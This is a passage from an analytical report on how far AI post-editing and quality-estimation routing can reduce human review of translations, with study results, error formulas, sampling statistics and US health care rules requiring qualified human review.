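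Automatic post-editing improved Google's drafts. Each system translated the same segments, so judging by the shares, post-editing left about 23 percent fewer errors and 32 percent fewer major and critical ones. The errors left, more than three quarters of the original number, may include new ones. Human post-editors had cut major errors by more than four fifths in the Dutch news texts with planted errors. That is a much larger reduction, although the texts and drafts were too different for a direct comparison.

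The language model did better when correcting a draft than when translating the same sentences directly, with the same style rules and reviewed examples in both cases. It did worse with the company's usual mix of drafts, which includes old translations of similar but not identical sentences. These near matches made up 19 percent of the segments but 33 percent of the severe errors. A human wrote or approved the old translation, so it reads well, but it translates a slightly different sentence. The model may have accepted it for the same reasons that people accept a fluent draft.

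The results for marketing texts are the most relevant to culture. In these texts, automatic post-editing reduced severe errors from 0.09 to 0.06 per segment. The breakdown by error type is less informative. In every system, less than half a percent of the errors concerned local conventions such as date formats. About 0.1 percent were "verity" errors, which in this scheme include references the audience will not understand. Style errors made up roughly 30 percent and would normally include a wrong level of formality, but the study does not report how many of them would have bothered a customer.

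Reviewed examples and style rules help a model repeat earlier decisions. If a bank in Madrid has decided to address its customers as *usted*, its archive contains thousands of sentences that do so, and a model can copy them. An archive doesn't help with a phrase nobody has translated before, such as the cheese shop's "Will you brie mine?" It can even do harm when the readers change, since a model that takes its examples from letters to customers in Spain may follow the conventions of Spain in a letter for Mexico.

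### Too few edits and too many

A post-editor must also know when to leave a sentence alone. *LangMark* (2025), by researchers at Welocalize and Duke University, was built to test this. It contains 206,983 segments of English marketing text from the software company Smartsheet, with machine translations into seven languages and corrections by professional translators. Many drafts are correct sentences that do not suit the context. In one Spanish draft, "our people" became the people of a nation, although the company meant its staff. In a German draft, a business "pitch" became the black substance used on roofs.

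The researchers gave each draft to eight models, most of them from 2024, along with 20 similar sentences and their approved translations. They measured how closely each model's output matched the human correction. GPT-4o improved the drafts in six of the seven languages. Four others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved them in some languages and made them worse in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini made them worse in all seven. The drafts were hard to improve because they came from a translation system trained for this client.

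All eight models made fewer edits than the human post-editors. The models that edited less scored best, because the others often changed sentences that were already right. The measure favours making fewer edits, as *LangMark* acknowledges. A model that fixes a real problem in different words from the human can score lower than one that changes nothing. The models did especially badly on short segments that needed correction, probably because a heading of two or three words gives so little context. Puns and cultural references tend to appear in slogans and subject lines, which are often that short.

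Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, found extreme under-editing in Sinhala, an official language of Sri Lanka. They fine-tuned small open models on thousands of professionally corrected translations from English. In a sample of 200 literary segments that all needed correction, a Gemma model with one billion parameters copied 71.5 percent of the drafts unchanged, and only 4.0 percent of its outputs matched the human version. Across all the literary test segments, its output was slightly further from the human corrections than the drafts were.

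The model's confidence was about the same whether its decisions were right or wrong, so a company could not have used it to decide which sentences to send to a human. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.95 both to words it had rightly copied and to words it should have changed. For the changes it made, the average was 0.81 for useful edits and 0.80 for unnecessary ones.

Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the human corrections were too inconsistent to learn from. Nearly half of the edits to the literary texts were purely stylistic, and post-editors had made different, equally defensible choices. The same model improved the translations when the drafts were so poor that most edits corrected clear mistakes. It also improved drafts in Marathi, which were about as good as the Sinhala literary ones. Removing the stylistic edits from the training data did not help, perhaps because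 the rest were inconsistent too. This is worrying for cultural errors, since people often disagree about how to correct them, and sometimes about whether they are errors.

Results from small models trained on one task are weak evidence about the best general models. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning, and its edits also moved the text further from the human corrections. But they measured distance in changed words, so a good paraphrase would have counted against it.

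Other models edit far more translations than human post-editors do. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (May 2026) gave open models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families translations by professional human translators in 54 languages to improve. Among the translations that passed a quality filter, human post-editors had changed 52.2 percent, while the models changed 87 to 99 percent. Without the filter, the human figure was 42.8 percent.

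A high editing rate does not prove that the edits were bad. Some segments were whole paragraphs, and any change to one counted as an edit. Gemma 4 31B edited more than nine drafts in ten and still improved the average score from MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation errors. The OLMo models made the drafts considerably worse. The study had no human judges for the edited texts, so it is unknown whether readers would have preferred Gemma's versions to the translators'.

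The models were also slightly more likely to revise drafts that departed from the English wording, whereas the human post-editors had leaned slightly towards revising literal ones. This could be a problem for humour and idioms, where a good translator often has to depart from the English. But the tendency was weak, with a correlation of about −0.1 for most models, and it means little for a model that changes nearly every sentence. When they revised a draft, most models made the wording less literal more often than they made it more literal.

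How much a model edits seems to depend heavily on its instructions and training, and only loosely on how many errors the draft contains, which makes the two kinds of failure easier to reconcile. The *LangMark* prompt stated that a draft might not need any changes and included approved examples, while the prompt in the study of human drafts asked for improvement. The Sinhala models were trained on data in which copying was often the safest choice.

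*CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control over-editing by leaving each decision to a translator. The system has seven machine reviewers, each responsible for one aspect of the text, such as accuracy, terminology, suitability for the audience or local conventions. This division addresses a complaint from a professional interviewed for the study, who said that an ordinary chatbot "often rewrites everything at once." Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators finished in 33.8 percent less time with the system than with GPT-5.3's chat interface, and their translations scored higher on BLEU and COMET. The study compared the system with a chatbot rather than with unaided work, and neither score measures whether the audience reviewer caught any cultural errors.

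### Consistency, cost and steady improvement

The case for letting models review translations is stronger than these error rates suggest, because human review is also poor. Revisers in one experiment noticed only a third of the tailoring errors, and trained annotators who repeated their work two months later marked few of the same errors. Models also don't tire over hundreds of emails, and a company can give them the same instructions in 50 languages. *JuICE* reports that when a model points out errors people had overlooked, they agree that many of them are errors.

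LLM judges are less consistent than they look, however. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that they can favour an option because of its position, prefer their own output or that of related models, and change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. Its researchers had models label thousands of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, but checked the labels against 500 items they had judged themselves. Models' preference for their own output is a particular danger when the one that wrote *patitos de hule* also reviews it. Using a different company's model may reduce the danger, although two models trained on much the same English text could have the same gap in their knowledge.

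Consistency can also make an error worse. If five tired people each overlook a wrong greeting now and then, some customers will still receive the right one, but a model that can't recognize the mistake may approve it in every letter. A second check by the same model then adds little, whereas a second person from the readers' country might notice the mistake at once.

The cost argument is much harder to answer. Wang and Wu list prices of $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output for their judge, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. A check that used 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost less than three cents. Diagnosis and repair together took an average of 17.6 seconds per segment, about half the time human annotators typically needed just to mark and score one, and a company can run thousands of checks at once. But somebody has to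 deal with the false alarms. At the precision of the best judges in *JuICE*, about half of the marks would not match a confirmed error. Amazon's system also depended on an archive of many thousands of translations, which the company had to collect first.

Models keep improving, and larger ones generally make better reviewers. In *JuICE*, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In a French test of Amazon's system, the COMET score rose with each stronger judge, from 88.3 with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 90.8 with Claude Opus 4.5. Models newer than these may already do considerably better.

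As language models get better at reviewing, they may improve last on cultural errors. *JuICE* reports a smaller gap between thin and thick errors among the weaker judges, which suggests that the stronger ones had improved most on errors that anyone can check. If so, a client could learn little from a rising overall score about how well a model finds thick errors, such as those involving jasmine or rubber ducks. To test a new model on these, the client would need a set of thick errors that local readers had already confirmed, and would have to count how many the model finds without a hint.

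## How much human review can be cut

A company can spend less on human review by having post-editors correct everything more lightly, by sending them only the segments most likely to be wrong (known as routing), or by having them check a random sample. A simple formula helps to compare these options:

Errors left = F × (1 − r × d)

F is the number of faulty segments in the draft, r is the share of them that reach a human, and d is the share of those that the human fixes. Suppose a draft has 10,000 segments and 200 are faulty, so F is 200. A reasonable starting value for d is 0.625, the share of planted errors that translators fixed without highlights in van Tellingen and colleagues' study.

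| Arrangement | Segments a human reads | r | d | Faulty segments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 0 | n/a | 200 |
| Random 30 percent | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.625 | about 163 |
| Routing that catches 60 percent of the faults | 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 125 |
| The same routing, with more careful reading | 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 92 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 1 | 0.625 | 75 |

These figures are only illustrative, and a real router could do much better or worse. Routing always leaves more errors than full review if people read the routed segments no more carefully than they would have read the whole text. If more careful reading raises d from 0.625 to 0.9, the router has to catch about 69 percent of the faulty segments (0.625 ÷ 0.9) to match full review. In *JuICE*, the best LLM judge found only 55 percent of the known cultural errors.

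The formula treats all faults as equally hard to fix, but the ones that software misses may also be the hardest for people. Suppose post-editors would fix 80 percent of the 120 faults that the router catches, but only 36 percent of the 80 that it misses. Full review would still leave about 75 faults, while routing would leave 104 instead of the 125 that the formula predicts. Reading the other 7,000 segments would fix only about 29 more faults. Routing looks better here only because full review is worse than it seems at finding the difficult errors, which probably include cultural errors in fluent sentences.

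The formula also leaves out errors that post-editors introduce. If they added an error to one correct segment in every 500 they read, full review would introduce about 20 errors and routing about six.

A better draft reduces F before anyone reviews it. Kayano and Sugawara also compared ChatGPT's translations of Japanese investor texts with the companies' official English versions. ChatGPT made the fewest errors when it post-edited to a written specification. The official translations had the most errors, particularly in style, a category that included wrong register. This is some evidence about cultural quality, but it comes from two evaluators and one kind of text.

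### Lighter editing of everything

With lighter editing, r stays at 1 and d falls. In the example, a light edit that fixed 37.5 percent of the faults would leave 125, as many as the routing with unchanged care, and one that fixed more would leave fewer. But the post-editor still has to read all 10,000 segments, so lighter editing saves time only through fewer changes, which may save little, as in the Vonnegut experiment.

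There is little direct evidence about how lighter editing affects quality. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the translators edited less than the specialists and left more errors, but the groups also differed in how well they knew the subject.

Under the usual rules for light post-editing, a post-editor might correct a wrong policy number but leave *Querida Carmen* in the letter to a widow. A client could instead ask post-editors to ignore wording they merely dislike and fix anything that would mislead, offend or puzzle the reader. This would save some of the time they spend polishing, though none of the studies above tested it.

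Software may also help people read everything faster. *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025) found that student translators working from English into Chinese finished significantly sooner when they could see an estimated quality score for each sentence. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, highlights saved professionals no measurable time. One score per sentence may be quicker to use than highlights that the translator has to check and remove, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

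### Routing and quality thresholds

Routing usually relies on quality estimation scores. A company picks a threshold, sends every segment with a worse score to a post-editor and publishes the rest. A strict threshold sends many good segments to post-editors, while a lax one allows more segments with errors to be published.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, explain how to choose the threshold. A human first checks a sample and labels each segment as faulty or clean. The company then sorts the sample by score and counts what each possible threshold would catch. Their illustration has ten segments, six of them faulty, with scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best):

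| Send segments scoring at or below | Segments sent | Faulty segments caught (of 6) | Clean segments sent (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 95 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

One of the faulty segments scored 100, so only full review would catch it. A fluent sentence with a cultural error could easily score that high too.

A company can work out how many faults would remain if it reviewed as many segments as it can afford, or how many segments it has to review to keep faults to a number it will tolerate. Both calculations assume that post-editors fix every fault they see, and Garland and Berger say that users should adjust them if this isn't true. The adjustment can show that a target is impossible to meet. If a client will accept 50 faulty segments in the example of 10,000, no threshold is good enough, because even full review leaves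 75.

A company can also put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose publishing a faulty segment costs as much as ten needless checks. Sending more segments to post-editors is then worthwhile as long as the added segments include fewer than ten clean ones for every faulty one. In the illustrative routing, the 3,000 segments contain 120 faulty ones and 2,880 clean ones, or 24 clean for every faulty one. At this price, the company is already reviewing too much, even if its post-editors catch every error. For rare errors, routing makes economic sense only if the errors are costly or the scores identify them very accurately. Garland and Berger acknowledge that a single price is crude, since errors differ in how much harm they do.

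The sample needs the same languages, subject, type of text and translation system as the real work, so a company that changes its language model should check its threshold again. Garland and Berger's preliminary tests suggest that the sample needs roughly 50 faulty and 50 clean segments. If 2 percent of segments are faulty, finding 50 faulty ones means checking about 2,500. A company worried about cultural errors also needs checkers who can recognise them, because a threshold based on grammar mistakes and mistranslations may not work for errors in tone.

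In *RouteLMT*, Luo, Liu and colleagues argue that the choice between a small translation model and a large one should depend on how much the large one would improve the translation. Similarly, whether to involve a person should depend on how much they would improve it, which a low score doesn't always indicate. An expert could spend an hour on a pun with no equivalent and the translation may still score badly. An editor could fix a wrong greeting in seconds, but it may go unreviewed because the translation scored well.

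### Better translations are harder to sort

Quality estimation seems to work less well as translations improve. Garland and Berger tested it on translations from 2023 by measuring the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty segment gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Chinese–English translations, Google's MetricX scored 0.81 on output from the weakest of three translation systems and 0.72 on output from the best.

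For English–German, GEMBA-MQM, a judge built on GPT-4, scored 0.83 on the weakest system but only 0.69 on translations by GPT-4 itself. CometKiwi, which does not use GPT-4, did slightly worse than GEMBA-MQM on the other two systems and slightly better on GPT-4's translations. A judge that misses the kinds of errors its own model makes when translating would produce this pattern, but the differences between the two judges are within the margin of error.

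*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, March 2026) found a similar decline using newer translations. The data came from a real project that translated about 6,000 English Wikipedia sentences into French. For each sentence, two native French speakers could see nine machine translations, made by four conventional translation models and by two language models with various prompts. They chose one or combined several, then corrected the result. The researchers then tested how well quality estimation predicted how close each candidate was to the final text.

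The candidates from the language model DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the final text, as measured by COMET and by the number of edits needed to turn the candidate into the final text. They needed about 12 edits per 100 words, compared with 26 to 33 for the others. But CometKiwi, whose scores the post-editors could see, ranked DeepSeek-R1 only fifth on average, so the post-editors evidently often ignored those scores.

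When CometKiwi predicted the COMET scores, the rank correlation averaged 0.49 for the conventional models and 0.43 for the language models. It was 0.53 for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The number of edits was harder to predict, and MetricX's correlation was only 0.20 for the conventional models and 0.15 for the language models.

The decline may have occurred partly because, when nearly all of a system's translations are good, the differences between them are small and hard to rank. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the software also lacks the factual knowledge to judge specialised terms. The same weakness would affect the names of films and institutions, although the study did not test cultural errors separately. It covers one language pair and encyclopedic text, and both COMET and the edit count are imperfect measures of quality. The post-editors also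 knew which system had produced each candidate, so DeepSeek-R1's reputation may have influenced their choices.

Using the difficulty of the source sentence to decide which translations people should review did not look promising either. Sentence length had almost no relationship with the number of edits. The best predictor was how low a probability a small translation model assigned to its own translation, but its correlation with the number of edits was only about 0.15 for most systems. Sending only long sentences to people would therefore have saved little work, and it would have missed short slogans and greetings, which often contain cultural errors.

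General-purpose scores can also fail on a company's own texts. Hämmerl and colleagues used software menus, technical documents and other commercial material to test whether automatic scoring could distinguish a professional's corrected translation from the draft it replaced. CometKiwi did little better than guessing, and a judge based on GPT-4.1 did worse. In one example, an English test sentence contained a blank for the reader to fill in. CometKiwi gave 78.9 points to a German translation that kept the blank and 84.2 to one that filled it with an invented word.

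Training CometKiwi on the company's past post-edits raised its accuracy, and 15,000 examples were enough. For some details, such as spacing and long numbers, the researchers had to add artificial examples, and they suggest that simple rules may still be useful. A company could write similar rules for cultural risks and send every greeting, subject line, joke, holiday and film title to a human, whatever its score. These rules would catch some fluent errors that the score misses, but they need to be tested on real texts.

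### Errors that the router shares with the translator

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, explain why a language model may be poor at choosing which of another model's translations need human review. They collected 3,456 inputs, in 109 languages, that are hard for leading systems to translate. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word *sestry*, which means female nurses. A model that fails to infer the nurses' gender when translating may also miss the error when checking another model's translation.

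To fix this, the researchers give the judge a specific rule for each input. In this case, the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman, which a model can easily check once someone has pointed it out. A company can do the same for known problems, such as the name of a holiday in its standard email, but it cannot write a rule for an error that nobody has anticipated.

A judge can also have a general preference for one kind of translation. *FACET*, an LLM judge entered in a 2026 competition for translation evaluation, ranked human post-editing first or second in every language pair that included it. Post-editing had an average rank of 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the post-edited texts may have been more polished, or that the judge may tolerate translations that stay close to the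 source and penalise freer ones. If the second explanation is right, a router based on this judge could publish the literal *patitos de hule* without review and send the freer *juguetes* to a post-editor.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a judge that scores translations against a list of criteria. On 651 translations between Chinese and English, the judge's repeated scores varied far less than those of ten human annotators. This makes a score threshold more dependable, because a translation that passes is less likely to fail when it is scored again. It does not make the threshold better at finding cultural errors, since a judge can misjudge a greeting the same way every time.

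WMT (2026), an annual conference on machine translation, ran a competition to identify error-free segments that need no human intervention. A system presented at the 2026 *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* combines the outputs of several language models to classify translations as publishable or not, where publishable means having no major or critical errors. Under this definition, a letter with an overly familiar greeting can be publishable if annotators class the greeting as a minor error because the information is correct.

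The hardest part is judging individual segments. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that use a human reference translation did better on single segments. A router has to judge single segments without a reference.

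The developers of another system, AIDA Agents, report in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the same European association that 70 to 98 percent of segments in an industrial test were ready to publish without human post-editing. This figure measures general quality. Even at 98 percent, 200 segments in a job of 10,000 would not be ready, and the company would still have to find them.

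### Methods with a statistical guarantee

Some methods are meant to put an upper limit on how often a quality estimate is wrong. The best known is conformal prediction, which turns a single predicted score into a range. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested it on translations in 16 language pairs. The method needs a calibration set of translations that people have already scored. For each translation, the software calculates the gap between its predicted score and the human score, then divides that gap by the prediction's estimated uncertainty.

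With 1,000 such translations and a target of 90 percent, the software takes the 901st smallest result and uses it to set the width of the ranges for new translations. On average, at least 90 percent of these ranges will contain the score a human would give. Most of the older methods tested produced ranges that were too narrow, and this correction brought their coverage up to the target.

The guarantee covers only predicted scores, not how many faulty segments a company will publish. It also holds only on average, and Zerva and Martins found that the ranges were less reliable for some languages and levels of quality until they calibrated each group separately. In their experiments, the software had access to a human reference translation, which a router does not. If the human scorers overlooked a cultural error, the range will predict a score that is too high.

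The calibration texts also have to be typical of the new ones. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, Giovannotti (2023) tested a related method on six language pairs and confirmed that it works best when this condition holds. A company that calibrates on help pages and then translates Valentine's Day emails has no guarantee.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a more general method that could limit published errors directly. Applied to routing, it would require the following:

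(faulty calibration segments left unsent + 1) ÷ (calibration segments + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 1,000 calibration segments and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold could exempt at most nine faulty calibration segments from review. On average, no more than 1 percent of new segments would then be both faulty and unreviewed. Neither of the translation studies tested this use of the method, so it is an extrapolation, and the guarantee depends on people having labelled the calibration segments correctly.

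### Savings measured in practice

In *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow*, Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues (2021) measured how much time routing could save. They used two sets of English texts from a European public body that handles consumer complaints: 966 sentences from complaints, which staff needed to understand, and 114 from the body's website. Professional post-editors corrected every machine translation into Dutch and French while software recorded their time. Other professional translators then judged whether the raw and edited versions were acceptable. From these records, the researchers calculated how much time each threshold would have saved.

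These are the results for Dutch:

| Text | Sentences sent to post-editors | Share sent (%) | Post-editing time (%) | Acceptable translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | All | 100 | 100 | 97.7 |
| Complaints | Score below 0.95 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| Complaints | Score below 0.90 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| Complaints | None | 0 | 0 | 54.1 |
| Website | All | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
| Website | Score below 0.95 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 97.9 |
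| Website | Score below 0.90 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 94.7 |
| Website | None | 0 | 0 | 90.5 |

Routing saved a quarter of the time on the website with no loss of acceptability, but almost any real saving on the complaints clearly reduced acceptability. The formula suggests, roughly, that this is because the router was only somewhat better than random selection at finding unacceptable complaint translations. At the 0.90 threshold, it sent 56 percent of the complaint sentences to post-editors and caught about 68 percent of the unacceptable translations, compared with 56 percent for a random selection of the same size. The 68 percent figure assumes that post-editors would have been equally successful with the translations the router missed.

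Sending fewer sentences to post-editors saves proportionally less time, because correcting a faulty sentence takes longer than checking a good one. Even a perfect router, which sent only the sentences that post-editors changed, would have cut the number of website sentences to review by 48 percent but the time by only 21 percent. For complaints, it would have saved only 6 percent of the time, because most sentences needed some correction.

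For the French website texts, raters accepted 86.5 percent of the raw translations but only 81.3 percent of the edited ones. The researchers suspect that the raters disagreed with each other, not that editing made the text worse. The website set is also so small that one sentence changes the result by about a percentage point. Because the post-editors worked through everything, the study cannot show whether they would have been more careful with a shorter list. It also measured general acceptability and did not count cultural errors.

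Three years later, *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google, compared 11 ways of combining human and machine work to produce a translation, using 460 English–German paragraphs and 1,175 Chinese–English sentences. The machine drafts in the table come from the top-ranked systems in a 2023 competition, and the model that corrected them was Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Expert annotators marked the errors with MQM, so lower scores are better.

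| Method | Error points per segment, English–German | Error points per segment, Chinese–English | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
| Human translation, human post-editing | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| Human translation, two rounds of human post-editing | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Human translation, model correction | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Machine translation, human post-editing | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
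| Machine translation, model correction | 3.36 | 1.94 | none |
| Machine translation alone | 3.30 | 2.22 | none |

The two methods that combined a human with a machine reached the top quality group in both languages. A second human post-editor added little, perhaps because similarly trained people overlook similar things. Human post-editors changed 68 percent of the machine's German segments but only 35 percent of the human translator's, even though the human translation had more error points. The researchers suggest people notice mistakes more easily in unfamiliar wording. If so, post-editors could become less alert as machine translations come to sound more human.

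The cost figures are estimates. The researchers did not report what they paid, but assumed that post-editing costs 60 percent as much as translating, based on earlier studies and internal data. They used MQM to count errors, including errors of style, but did not report cultural errors separately. The machine drafts are also now three years old. Even after human post-editing, annotators found at least one error in more than half of the machine-translated German segments.

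Studies of working translators since then mostly measure faster editing, not fewer segments to read:

| Study | People | Effect on time or cost | Quality measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alva-Manchego and colleagues | Professional post-editors | 25 percent less time on the Dutch website texts | General acceptability |
| Liu, Riley and colleagues | Professional translators | 40 percent lower cost than human translation, by assumption | General, with MQM |
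| Castaldo and colleagues | Four literary translators | 44 percent less time with GPT-4 drafts than from scratch | Creative solutions, which include some cultural ones |
| *CHORUS* | 30 licensed translators | 33.8 percent less time than with a chatbot | General, with BLEU and COMET |
| Van Tellingen and colleagues | Eight professional translators | No measurable saving from highlights | General, with planted errors of meaning |

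The percentages have different baselines, so a company cannot add them together. None of these studies counted the cultural errors that remained after human review was cut. The Italian literary study came closest, but all its translators worked through the whole text.

### Sampling and the rule of three

Sampling mainly measures how faulty a translation is, which helps reviewers decide whether the rest needs a full review. If a person checks 300 random segments out of 10,000 and corrects what they find, nearly all the faults in the text will remain.

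When the sample contains no errors, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share p of all segments is faulty. The chance that one random segment is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

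If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen segments and find no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of all segments are faulty. In a text of 10,000 segments, that could still mean up to about 100 faulty ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 segments without a fault.

This calculation assumes that the checker notices every fault. If they notice only 62.5 percent, the limit rises to 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6 percent. If they notice only a third, as Ipsen and Dam's revisers did with errors of tailoring, it rises to 3 percent. A sample with a few faults also gives a limit:

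| Faulty segments found in 300 | Upper limit if the checker finds every fault (%) | Upper limit if the checker finds 62.5 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Small samples are much weaker evidence than they seem. *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, includes a check of 60 machine-translated items. Annotators found only one inaccurate translation among the items that nobody had post-edited. If there were 30 such items, as the study's other figures suggest, the true error rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

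The segments also have to be chosen at random from the whole text. Three hundred consecutive sentences from one brochure show little about the other brochures, because errors tend to cluster by subject, author and type of text. A random sample can still miss the most important segments. A marketing campaign with 10,000 segments may have only 20 subject lines, and a sample of 300 would include fewer than one of them on average. The client should have a person check all 20 subject lines and a random sample of the rest.

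Sampling works best for errors that repeat. If a checker finds *Querida Carmen* in one letter, the company can search all the other letters for the same greeting and correct them together. A wrong allusion that occurs only once will probably not be in the sample.

A company that uses routing should also check a random sample of the segments it does not send to people. Otherwise it will learn about the router's false alarms but never about its misses. In the earlier example, the 7,000 unsent segments contain 80 faulty ones. A random sample of 300 would include about three of these, and a person who notices 62.5 percent of faults would find about two, with a 12 percent chance of finding none. The company should therefore repeat the check and combine the results before deciding to send people fewer segments.

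## Where human review is required and where it has been dropped

In American health care, the law limits how far an organisation can cut human review. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Some of them leave hospital with written instructions about their medicines, and a wrong translation can injure them before anyone finds the mistake.

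### The rule under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulations in 2024. These regulations bind virtually every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group.

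The passage on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces. A "qualified human translator" must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

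Medical articles often describe the rule as broader than it is. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, write that machine translations must undergo human review before they reach patients. The actual wording would probably let a clinic send an unreviewed notice about where to park, but almost any text about treatment would meet at least one of the three conditions. The word "non-literal" also covers idioms and comparisons, so if a hospital had issued the notice about rubber duckies, a translator would have had to review the Spanish.

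The regulations define a qualified translator as someone with demonstrated proficiency in both languages who can translate accurately and impartially, "without changes, omissions, or additions", while preserving the tone of the original. A bilingual nurse who looks over the draft does not necessarily qualify. The definition could, however, discourage a translator from replacing an American reference that would confuse the patient.

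The rule sets no standard for the review. The trade publication Slator reported that an earlier HHS version required a translator to check the text for accuracy and edit it as needed. The current version requires only that the translator review the translation, which is far less than the full post-editing described in ISO 18587. Lopez and colleagues found no detailed federal or professional guidance on how hospitals should use language models for translation.

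Recent changes in federal policy have raised doubts about whether the translation rule still applies. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) on 2 June that the other provisions remain in force, and the translation rule was still in the code on 20 July. The executive order that made English the official language applies only to federal agencies, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*, so hospitals and insurers keep their duties.

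The third change is harder to assess. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced the end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so only intentional discrimination violates the Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). The Section 1557 regulations are separate, but Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might try to rely on the change in court.

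### Patient instructions without review

When HHS proposed the current rule, it said the studies it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Later studies have had more varied results. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators scored a machine version and a human version of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

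| Language | Unreviewed machine translation (%) | Professional translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52 | 20 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 |

In one of the errors, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning about a test tube. In another, the changes in sensation that a patient could expect after surgery became changes in "poetry". A word that odd might well prompt a family to phone the hospital, but readers of a third translation had no reason to phone, because it left out the line telling patients to take their rescue medicine.

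The hospital chose Microsoft's conventional translation system over a language model after a trial with two sets of instructions per language, partly because its managers feared that a language model would invent text. The study's results therefore provide little evidence about language models. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian and judged the potential for harm to be 6 percent or less. The two studies used different texts and scoring, so the better Chinese result may not be due to the systems alone.

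In Chinese, 20 of the 34 professionally translated sets contained at least one error that could affect care, compared with 30 of the machine-translated sets. So a hospital that bans machine translation would still need someone to check the human translator's work.

### Patient instructions after post-editing

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested post-editing directly. The study used 20 texts, averaging about 75 words, that doctors at a children's hospital had written for families. Each text had three translations in each of six languages: one by ChatGPT-4o, one by ChatGPT-4o and post-edited by a professional linguist, and one by a professional working from scratch. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

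Armenian showed the largest benefit. Its raw machine translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the professional ones 3.6 and the post-edited ones 3.9. Across all the languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5 percent of the time and the professional one 28.4 percent. Post-editing averaged 7.1 minutes per text, and translation from scratch 16.8. At that rate, a 250-word page would take about 24 minutes instead of 56.

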